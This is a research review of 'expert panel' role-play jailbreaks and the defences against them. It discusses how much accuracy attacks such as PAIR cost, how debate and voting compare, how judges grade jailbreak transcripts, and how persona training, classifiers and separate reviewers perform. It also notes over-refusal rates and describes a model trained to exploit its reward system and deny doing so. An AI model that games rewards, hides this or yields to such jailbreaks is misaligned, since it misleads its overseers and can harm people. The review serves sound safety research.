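Checking whether dangerous instructions work is difficult and sometimes dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They gave some models a system prompt that forbade a topic such as mathematics or biology, and fine-tuned others on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on Anthropic's existing refusal training and reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs, drugs or other alarming subjects. The model refused 92.8% of these.

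The rewording could itself have made the problems harder, so the researchers also produced versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (accuracy of the unrestricted model − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / accuracy of the unrestricted model

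Refusals don't count toward the second accuracy, so a jailbreak that the model often refuses can still have a low tax. If the unrestricted model in the invented example gave useful answers 80% of the time, the panel's tax would be (80 − 30) / 80, or 62.5%.

The measured losses in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to about 92%. One of the largest came from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the grade-school problems, but PAIR reduced that by about 91%, to roughly 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of answered questions reduced accuracy only slightly. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning both obtained answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

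In one published case, the question compared two workers' pay, and the correct difference was 20 kilograms of cargo. The jailbroken model complied and gave a detailed explanation, but it divided the shipments wrongly in one step and arrived at 7. A judge who checked only whether the model complied would have counted the jailbreak as a complete success.

The restrictions themselves don't seem to have caused the loss, since a simple instruction that cancelled the system prompt's prohibition restored the answers with no drop in accuracy. Success rate had no clear relation to the tax, so a high success rate doesn't show whether the answers are good. The tax wasn't consistently lower for larger models or higher for harder problems.

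Other studies report mixed results. According to Nikolić and colleagues, the StrongREJECT benchmark paper (2024) found that jailbreaks lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but AgentHarm (2024), a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, found little loss from the one jailbreak it tested.

For panels, PAIR is the most relevant of the eight attacks because its rewriting can use role-play and fictional scenarios. But it can also use emotional manipulation, and an automated rewriter may garble the question. The researchers tried to limit garbling in Tree of Attacks with Pruning by instructing the rewriter to preserve the core of each question, and the Llama model still lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems. If the rewriter followed that instruction, this suggests that the text around a question can lower accuracy even when the question stays intact.

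Nobody has measured the tax for a panel. It could be high because the model has to write a conversation between characters while working on the problem, or low because the format has the model reason in steps, which often helps. Tests of the panel on ordinary questions give some idea of which is more likely.

### Does a panel give better answers to harmless questions?

The largest test comes from *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, which put university course questions to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023 using eight kinds of prompt. These are GPT-4's scores on the questions in English for five of them:

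| Prompt | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 51.8% | 62.4% |
| Three experts answer in separate calls, then a vote | 53.4% | 67.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning in one voice | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Panel of three experts in one prompt | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Step-by-step answer, then a check by the same model | 63.3% | 70.0% |

The margins of error are about 1.7 percentage points for multiple choice and 2 for open questions. On multiple choice, plain step-by-step reasoning without any experts did at least as well as the panel, which gained more than 11 points over a direct question. Three expert personas that answered without writing out their reasoning (second row) gained less than 2 points. The reasoning steps therefore probably account for nearly all of the panel's advantage on multiple choice.

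On open questions, the panel did no better than asking the question directly, and it scored 5.6 points below step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 graded these answers itself, and in a comparison with teaching staff, its grades matched theirs less than half the time. The average grades were closer, so the gap may be real, but its exact size is unreliable.

Compared with a direct question, the panel prompt lowered the score of the weaker model, GPT-3.5, in 22 of the 35 courses that had multiple-choice questions, raised it in 11 and left it unchanged in two. In the largest course, with 676 questions, GPT-3.5 got 51.3% right when asked directly and 43.8% with the panel. The panel raised GPT-4's score in the same course from 56.4% to 77.1%. A panel seems to help only if the model can keep track of several lines of reasoning.

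*Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* used much smaller models to decide from a transcript whether a speaker was cognitively impaired, which is a narrower task. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | No panel | Three unspecified experts | Three experts with named specialties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The two larger models improved with a panel, and the smallest got worse. Specialists did better than anonymous experts in all three models, but the two prompts also differed in other instructions, so the job titles may not explain the difference.

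These numbers are shaky. The study's abstract gives LLaMA 8B a starting score of 0.65, which would cut its gain from 0.16 to 0.06, and several of the differences stated in the text don't match the scores beside them. The test set had only 71 people, of whom 35 were impaired. A program that labeled all 71 as impaired would have been right 49% of the time and missed no impaired person, for an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.71 for the best panel. The baseline model gave only a label, so the study can't separate the effect of the experts from the effect of reasoning in steps, which was the most important comparison in the engineering study.

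### Discussion or just more answers?

A panel could still help if discussion corrected mistakes. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this for separate agents by distinguishing the effect of voting from the effect of debate. They recorded the majority answer of five agents before any debate, and again after the agents had revised their answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for the version in which every agent reads every other agent's answer.

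| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five agents, vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting helped, but debating afterwards lost part of the gain on average. Choi and colleagues tested three ways of arranging the debate, each at three lengths, on both models. Half of those 18 averages were below the single agent's, although they describe debate as consistently better than a single agent.

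They also offer a mathematical account of why talk alone might not help. Each agent has a set of numbers that represent its belief in each possible answer, and it picks an answer with a probability proportional to those numbers. After each round, it adds one to an answer's number for every agent that gave that answer. Suppose all five agents start with 6 for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers in the first round will be correct. An agent that reads all five, including its own, then has an expected belief in the correct answer of

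(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

which is where it began. In a lucky round with five correct answers, the belief rises to 11/15, or 73%. In a round with only one, it drops to 7/15, or 47%. The ups and downs cancel out, a property that mathematicians call a martingale. A majority vote among the five independent first answers, meanwhile, is correct 68% of the time.

The theoretical model assumes that agents count answers without judging them, although a persuasive argument can obviously influence agents beyond adding to the count. As the theory predicts, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat over the rounds in the experiments. When the researchers used the known correct answers to freeze every agent that had reached one, the five-round average for Qwen rose to 82.9%. Discussion could therefore be valuable if the agents knew which answers to keep.

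Giving the agents different personas didn't change the result much. On school mathematics, a team of an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 93.7% by voting and 80.3% after two rounds of debate, about the same as its average member alone. On medical questions, though, debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%, so a team suited to the subject may gain a little from debate.

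A panel in a single prompt is in a worse position than any of these teams because its experts don't give independent answers that can be counted. When they all agree at the end, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right than matching answers from three separate calls. The same applies to harmful answers, where a confident consensus among invented experts doesn't make an instruction more likely to work.

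These studies give little reason to expect a panel to improve on a good step-by-step answer, but they also don't show that it would do as badly as PAIR did. The panel roughly matched ordinary reasoning when GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions, and a model that doesn't tend to refuse may behave differently from one that does.

### Grading a transcript in which the experts disagree

Anyone who measures panels directly has to grade replies that mix refusal with compliance. Suppose the first persona declines to help, the second gives a complete forbidden answer, and the third objects and ends with a harmless summary. A grader who gives weight to the objections, or reads only the end, will miss the forbidden answer.

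Graders can also make the opposite error. Three impressively titled experts may discuss a harmful subject at length without saying anything usable, and a grader who rewards detail and cooperation will score that highly. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* partly addresses the first error by requiring its judge to report a harm score, a refusal and a disclaimer in separate fields. A reply can then count as both a refusal and a high-harm answer, provided the judge model doesn't treat the two as mutually exclusive. But those fields don't record which voice refused, or whether the refusal came before or after the harmful part.

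HAJailBench gives an idea of how reliable such judges are in general. Its human annotators, instructed to ignore polished style, scored each response from 1 to 10 by how much it would materially help harmful use. By that standard, the transcript above should score 9 or 10 despite its two objections. When the scores from the first annotator and two judge models differed by more than two points, two more people reviewed the case without seeing the models' scores.

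Lin and colleagues then compared automated judges with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If 70 of 100 responses are safe and a judge calls all 100 safe, it agrees with the labels 70% of the time but gets a kappa of 0. LlamaGuard3-8B, a model trained to classify unsafe content, scored about 0, while GPT-4o, which was only given the grading rules, scored 0.76.

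The paper's own method is a small debate among separate model calls. It first filters out clear refusals. For the remaining responses, it picks five aspects of safety that suit the case and removes irrelevant text. A critic then argues that the response is harmful, while a defender looks for innocent readings or mitigating context. After up to three rounds, a judge reads the exchange and gives a score. With Qwen3-14B in all the roles, kappa was 0.73, nearly as high as GPT-4o's, at 46% of the estimated cost.

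Without debate, the same system scored 0.57. One round raised the score to 0.70 and three rounds raised it to 0.73, after which it fell slightly. Debate seems to help more here than in *Debate or Vote*, perhaps because the opposed roles of critic and defender require them to look for different evidence. But some of the gain might come from querying the model more often. The full system costs more than three times as much as the version without debate, and the main comparisons don't include a plain vote among several independent verdicts from the same model.

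None of this tests the judge on a panel's transcript, where each stage could plausibly go wrong. The first step might treat an opening objection as a refusal of the whole request. The clean-up step is meant to remove wrappers such as role-play, but in a panel the harmful content is inside the role-play, and deleting one expert's lines could change the verdict in either direction. The defender could cite the objecting expert as mitigating context, even though the objection doesn't change what the user has received. Before using such a judge on panels, an evaluator should collect a few hundred transcripts with mixed voices, have people label them, and measure how often the judge agrees with the labels.

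### What a fair test would look like

The studies so far change several things at once. A controlled test would vary three of them separately: whether the prompt asks for one voice or three, whether it sets up a fictional scene, and whether it claims that the speakers are experts. The test would use the same requests in all eight combinations and keep prompt and reply lengths as equal as possible, because three speakers otherwise get more room than one to say something harmful.

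The effect of extra voices is then the average difference between the three-voice and one-voice versions across the four combinations of the other two features. If the difference is large only when there is also a fictional scene, the effect of the voices depends on the scene. A second experiment could test rules about criticism and consensus once it is clear that the voices matter.

A test should compare the panel with both the request alone and a single expert asked three times in separate conversations, where a success means that any of the three answers is harmful. If the panel doesn't beat the repeated single expert, a user could do at least as well by repeating the single-expert prompt.

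A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so every request needs several samples. But more samples don't replace more requests, because replies to the same request tend to be similar. To distinguish 8% from 12% in the invented example by the usual standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a simple comparison would need about 880 separate requests in each condition. Using the same requests in every condition reduces that number, but the 100 requests in a typical jailbreak benchmark would probably still be too few.

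Graders who don't know the purpose of the experiment would mark both the whole transcript and the final answer. For the transcript, they would record whether any persona objected, whether any persona gave forbidden content, which of the two came first, and whether the content was correct.

Much of this work needs no dangerous material. Researchers could follow Nikolić and colleagues in training a model to refuse school mathematics, then put the problems to one expert persona and to a panel of three. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the experiment would measure both how often the panel overcomes the refusal and how much accuracy it loses in doing so. A refusal to do arithmetic is probably easier to overcome than a refusal to help with a weapon, so the success rates wouldn't carry over directly. A smaller set of real harmful requests, graded by specialists under controlled access,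 could check whether the ranking of the eight conditions stays the same.

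## What defends against these prompts, and at what cost?

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests whatever persona it is playing, screen prompts before the model answers, or check the answer as the model writes it. Each approach risks over-refusal, declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers built the defences below against jailbreaks in general or against single personas. None of the reported tests used a panel of experts, so any conclusion about panels is an inference.

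### Training the refusal to ignore the persona

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, start from a simple requirement. If a model refuses a harmful request in its plain form, it should also refuse when the prompt adds a persona. For a harmful request q and a persona p, they write this as

π(y_safe | p, q) ≈ π(y_safe | q)

where π(y_safe | …) is the probability that the model gives a safe answer. The persona may still change the style of the reply.

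Their training method is a form of self-play, in which an attacking program and the defended model improve in turn. The program searches for personas that make the current model comply, the researchers train the model on what it found, and the next search runs against the updated model. Training minimizes the sum

L = L_DPO + α L_SFT + λ L_PIC

The first term, direct preference optimization, favors safe answers over harmful ones when a persona is present. The second makes the model imitate good answers to ordinary requests, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The third is new. It compares the model's answers with and without the persona:

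L_PIC = average over p and q of D_KL( π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals 0 when they are identical. The weights α and λ set how much the second and third terms count. Training holds the persona-free distribution fixed, so the answers given with a persona move toward those given without one.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and that it refuses a plain request 95% of the time and the same request with a persona 30% of the time (both numbers are invented). The divergence is then 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.70), or about 0.96. If training raises the refusal rate with the persona to 90%, the divergence drops to about 0.02. But if the model complied with the plain request just as often as with the persona, the divergence would already be 0 and this term would not change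 the model's behavior, so the method also needs the preference term.

Li and colleagues tested two models from 2024. The personas in the main test were new to both models because a search had evolved them against a different one, Qwen3-Max. The table gives the average attack success rate over seven sets of harmful requests and the average refusal rate over five sets of harmless ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks that succeed | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks that succeed | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused |
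|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| Preference optimization only | 44.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Imitation only | 12.2% | 19.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the two ordinary training terms. Training with only those terms, without the persona comparison, lowered success rates to 9.9% for Qwen and 7.2% for Llama. Adding the comparison lowered them by another 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points, which for Qwen was nearly half of the remaining rate.

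The full method made both models refuse more harmless requests. For Qwen, it was a much better compromise than imitation alone. For Llama, it had the highest average refusal rate of the four, although Li and colleagues claim a similar advantage there.

The models' ordinary abilities changed little. Qwen's average over five measures of instruction-following and knowledge fell from 65.0% to 62.9%, mostly because of one set of science questions on which the simpler methods lost about as much. Llama's average stayed at 60%. Both models also played harmless characters nearly as well as before on a role-play benchmark, so they still responded to personas.

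But a panel prompt also adds a scenario and instructions, which mattered more than the persona in experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues. A model could therefore learn to ignore the personas and still be jailbroken by the rest of the prompt. Developers could use whole panel prompts in the same comparison instead of single personas. Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened the refusal direction while the model was running, which avoids retraining but worked unevenly across models.

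### Reasoning about the rules first

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes another kind of training, which teaches reasoning models the text of the company's safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before they answer. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the answers during training, so nobody has to write or label example replies. OpenAI used the method for its o-series of reasoning models. It looks well suited to panel prompts, because the model can work out what the user wants before it writes the first expert's reply.

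Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, doubt that current models use their reasoning this way. They studied four open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. A simple classifier could predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the classifier rated the refused prompt as the more likely refusal 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the model's internal state.

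The researchers then cut the reasoning off at various points and generated several final answers from each. With only the first 20% of the reasoning in place, the answers agreed about as consistently as if each beginning led to the same answer 95% of the time. About 74% of the apparent changes of mind came too late to matter, when the final answer was already practically certain.

Turning on reasoning changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, while the other three models complied with more of both. Ri and colleagues also tried existing methods for improving safety through reasoning, which mostly made models refuse more in general.

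*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis by disabling neurons that a model needs for reasoning. The model then reasoned much worse but refused about as well as before. The paper proposes training on worked-out safety reasoning and weighting the reasoning and the final answer separately in preference optimization. It reports better safety with little loss of usefulness.

Training on written rules could improve the model's early decision about a prompt, even if its visible reasoning rarely overturns that decision. The early signal also fits what Zhao and colleagues found in ordinary chat models, where refusal forms around the start of the reply. This suggests that, with a panel prompt, a developer shouldn't count on the model to reconsider once it has started planning the experts' lines.

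OpenAI's current evidence doesn't settle how much deliberative alignment contributes. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in its own and outside tests, including over longer interactions. It credits new training techniques for robustness, so the gain isn't specific evidence for deliberative alignment. To defend against misuse for cyberattacks, OpenAI combines trained refusals with separate classifiers and later detection of abuse.

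### Recognizing the attempt in the user's messages

A separate detector can check the prompt before or while the model answers. Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a detector on 91 successful jailbreak conversations from their student challenge. GPT-5 received only the user's messages and had to name the jailbreak technique or label the conversation benign. In a second condition, GPT-5's prompt also included their taxonomy of techniques.

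| Result | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Detected with and without the taxonomy | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without it | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

The taxonomy raised the detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%. Thirteen results improved and two worsened, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers had refined the taxonomy using the same collection of conversations, so it may fit those conversations better than it would fit others.

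GPT-5 was much worse at identifying the techniques. In a second task, it read the conversation up to the assistant's last reply and had to name the techniques that had worked. On average, it found 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. A detector can therefore flag a conversation as suspicious without identifying the technique, which matters for panels because the taxonomy has no separate entry for them.

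The larger problem is that the test contained no harmless conversations. A detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 would also have flagged a harmless panel of engineers discussing an exam question. Giarrusso and colleagues point out that missing an attack can be worse than blocking a harmless prompt. But most prompts are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate can affect far more people than the attacks do.

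### Reading the whole exchange

A classifier that checks the model's answer can look for forbidden content without identifying the prompt as a trick. Instructions for a chemical weapon are as useful to a reader when an expert on a simulated panel gives them as when the assistant gives them in its own voice.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers work on this principle. The company writes a list of what is allowed and forbidden, has language models generate examples from it, and trains classifiers on those examples. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

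That first version examined prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two resulting weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. Such attacks also made the model less accurate, an effect known as a jailbreak tax. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The wide gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

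The 2026 system instead uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes, each time in the context of the whole conversation. This should help with panels, in which one expert may supply the first half of an answer and another the second. The system can also stop the reply as soon as forbidden content appears, before the experts reach a conclusion.

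To save money, Cunningham and colleagues first run a check that needs much less computation. A probe scores each token with a learned weighted sum of the protected model's own activations. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no work. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word doesn't count as harm. If the running score crosses a threshold, the system also uses the larger classifier and combines the two results. Only about 5.5% of real traffic needed this second check.

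The table compares four versions. An attack is a "serious vulnerability" if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and the grading rubric rated each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts to break it | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
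| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, cheap one first | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computation. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The company also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the higher figure is the one published for the first version in 2025. Compared with the earlier design in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the two-classifier system refused slightly less often than the final one.

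The evidence on robustness is encouraging but weaker than the number of attempts suggests. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems are also hard to compare because they protected different models, and the researchers changed the testers' questions and rewards along the way. In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final system, no tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in the field.

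These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not block a prompt that asks a panel of personas to plan a fraud. Other subjects need their own rules and training data, and OpenAI has added activation-based classifiers for cyberattacks.

The larger classifier's verdict may also depend on which expert says a sentence. Because the classifier is a language model, a convincing scene or a series of objections could change its verdict, as they might change a human reader's. Developers would need to include harmful and harmless panels in its training data, then check that its verdict stays the same when they move a sentence from one expert to another.

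### Critics that the user doesn't control

The idea behind the panel, that several voices catch mistakes, can also be used for defence. In RedDebate, Asad and colleagues had three separate models answer a harmful request, read one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. They tested this on two groups of small open models. The most effective version added a fourth model to question the others' assumptions and request evidence. A classifier then labelled every answer.

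| Method, on HarmBench requests | Unsafe answers, first group | Unsafe answers, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Each model answers once | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Each model revises its own answer | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| The three models debate | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| They debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Each model criticizes itself using written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| They debate with a questioner and learned filters | 3.6% | 0.2% |

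Debate did better than unguided revision, consistent with Chern and colleagues' finding that a safer partner can improve an agent's answers. But on these requests, a model working alone with written rules did better than any debate without memory. The order reversed on a second set of requests, which spread the harm over a dialogue. Self-criticism left 8.1% and 11.2% of answers to that set unsafe, while debate with a questioner left 4.5% and 5.8%.

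The lowest rates came from filters that the system wrote itself. Whenever an answer was unsafe, a model summarized what had gone wrong and wrote a rule to block similar requests before the debaters see them. Most of the protection in that row therefore depends on recognizing requests similar to ones that led to unsafe answers before. Asad and colleagues report that their memory methods refused few harmless questions.

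Debate also made some answers worse. Models that began with a short, cautious reply sometimes gave unsafe answers after others challenged them or asked for more. This happened most often in the version where one agent attacked every answer and another praised it. Asad and colleagues consider these failures useful because the system can learn from them. Debate also used more tokens, about 2,100 per turn compared with 1,350 for self-criticism.

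Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, put the critic inside the same model by training a second persona into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers, then comes on so the second persona can review the answer, explain its judgment and end with "pass" or "fail". The user never sees the review, and the software removes it from the conversation, so it can't influence later answers.

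The main test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit quirks of its reward system and to deny doing so. When this model reviewed its own answers normally, it reported none of the exploits. With the adapter, it detected 96.6% of them and correctly passed 95.3% of clean answers. An ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 detected 46.1% from the text alone. The second persona seems to have had access to information in the model that an outside reader lacks.

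Dietz and colleagues also tested jailbreaks on two other models, counting a failure when the model gave harmful content and the reviewer passed it. None of the 30 attempts aimed only at the main model produced a failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and any attempts that the main model refused were also counted as successes for the reviewer. When an automated attacker targeted the reviewer, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. A short addition to the reviewer's instructions stopped all 50 further attempts on Qwen3-32B but didn't help Gemma-3-27B.

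A skeptical expert in a panel prompt offers much weaker protection than a separate reviewer instructed by the operator, even if its criticism sounds equally severe. Both criticize an earlier answer, but the attacker who writes the panel prompt decides what the expert may object to, and the expert's criticism arrives together with the answer. With a separate reviewer, the operator can hold the answer back until the review is finished.

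### Two panels about poisoning

A user might ask for a discussion among an emergency physician, a toxicologist and a nurse about how to treat a paracetamol overdose. A good answer covers how much of the drug is dangerous, how the risk depends on the time since the patient took it, and when to give the antidote. But no profession would justify answering a user who asks the same three characters how to poison a relative without the hospital noticing.

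The two prompts can have the same speakers, discussion rules and much of the same vocabulary. A filter that bans the format stops both, and one that looks for words such as "overdose" may too. The prompts differ in whether the answer would help someone save a patient or kill a person and hide it.

A ban on panel prompts would mostly affect people with ordinary questions. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 panel prompts are attacks. A ban would also block the 99,900 harmless ones. Now suppose a detector caught 78% of the attacks, the rate in the experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues, and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless prompts. It would affect far fewer harmless prompts than a ban, but they would still make up 1,998 of the 2,076 prompts it flagged. The detector would therefore be a poor basis for refusing prompts, but it could be good enough to select prompts for closer inspection, as the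 first stage of Anthropic's system does.

Banning the format also wouldn't do much to stop attackers. They could easily ask for one expert or an ordinary dialogue instead, just as rewording made some blocked DAN prompts work again in tests by Shen and colleagues. Attackers still need the forbidden content whatever format they use, so judging that content remains useful when the wording changes.

This suggests testing a panel prompt by removing the names, job titles and scene, then asking whether the model should provide what remains. The model should refuse the poisoning plan even if the panel includes a toxicologist. The overdose question is acceptable in either form, so a model that answers it when asked directly should also answer it as a panel. Li and colleagues state their requirement only for harmful requests, but developers could test harmless ones in the same way, by comparing how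 often a model refuses legitimate questions with and without the experts.

Some requests stay difficult after this test. A nurse and a person considering suicide might both ask how much of a drug is dangerous, and the answer would contain the same number. Hung and colleagues describe many such cases in specialist work. The surrounding conversation matters, and the best reply may be partial, such as how to recognize an overdose and get help immediately. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, including when the danger comes from the context, while refusing fewer harmless ones. That would be the right kind of improvement, but the assessment is OpenAI's own.

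Averages over all traffic can also hide over-refusal that is concentrated in certain fields. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Hypothetically, if scientists sent 1% of all messages and received all of the refusals in a system that refuses 0.05% of traffic, it would refuse 5% of their messages. A panel of toxicologists would be among the first to notice. Evaluations should therefore report refusals separately for medicine, chemistry, security and similar fields.

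### Attacks that the developers haven't seen

The usual objection to all these results is that they cover only existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about a defence will look for a way around it. In the split-personality experiment, the reviewer withstood 30 attempts that ignored it but only about four that took it into account.

The defences differ in how well their tests answer this objection. Li and colleagues tested with unfamiliar personas, but the search that produced them never ran against the defended models. A stricter test would run a new search against those models and report how many attempts it needs. RedDebate's filters come from past failures, so the evidence for them is strongest on requests that resemble those failures. GPT-5's detection rate comes from prompts that students wrote to fool a small Italian model when no detector was in place.

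The Constitutional Classifiers have faced the hardest test, because a program paid people to break them and let them change tactics after each failure. The program found no universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, but skilled testers outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic then added the probe, and the published results for the final system come from the same kind of program that had missed those jailbreaks.

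Developers combine defences, which helps more when the defences fail on different attacks. If a model's own training lets through 5% of attacks and a classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, 0.25% of attacks get past both when the failures are unrelated, but 5% do when the same attacks defeat both. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and external classifier agreed less closely than two external classifiers did, so combining them worked better.

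Trained refusals and output classifiers could complement each other against panel prompts. Role-play seems to weaken refusals around the start of the reply, while the classifier checks what the simulated experts write after that. To test this, an evaluator would have to run panel prompts through the whole system, let the attackers adapt, and count the harmful answers that reach the user.
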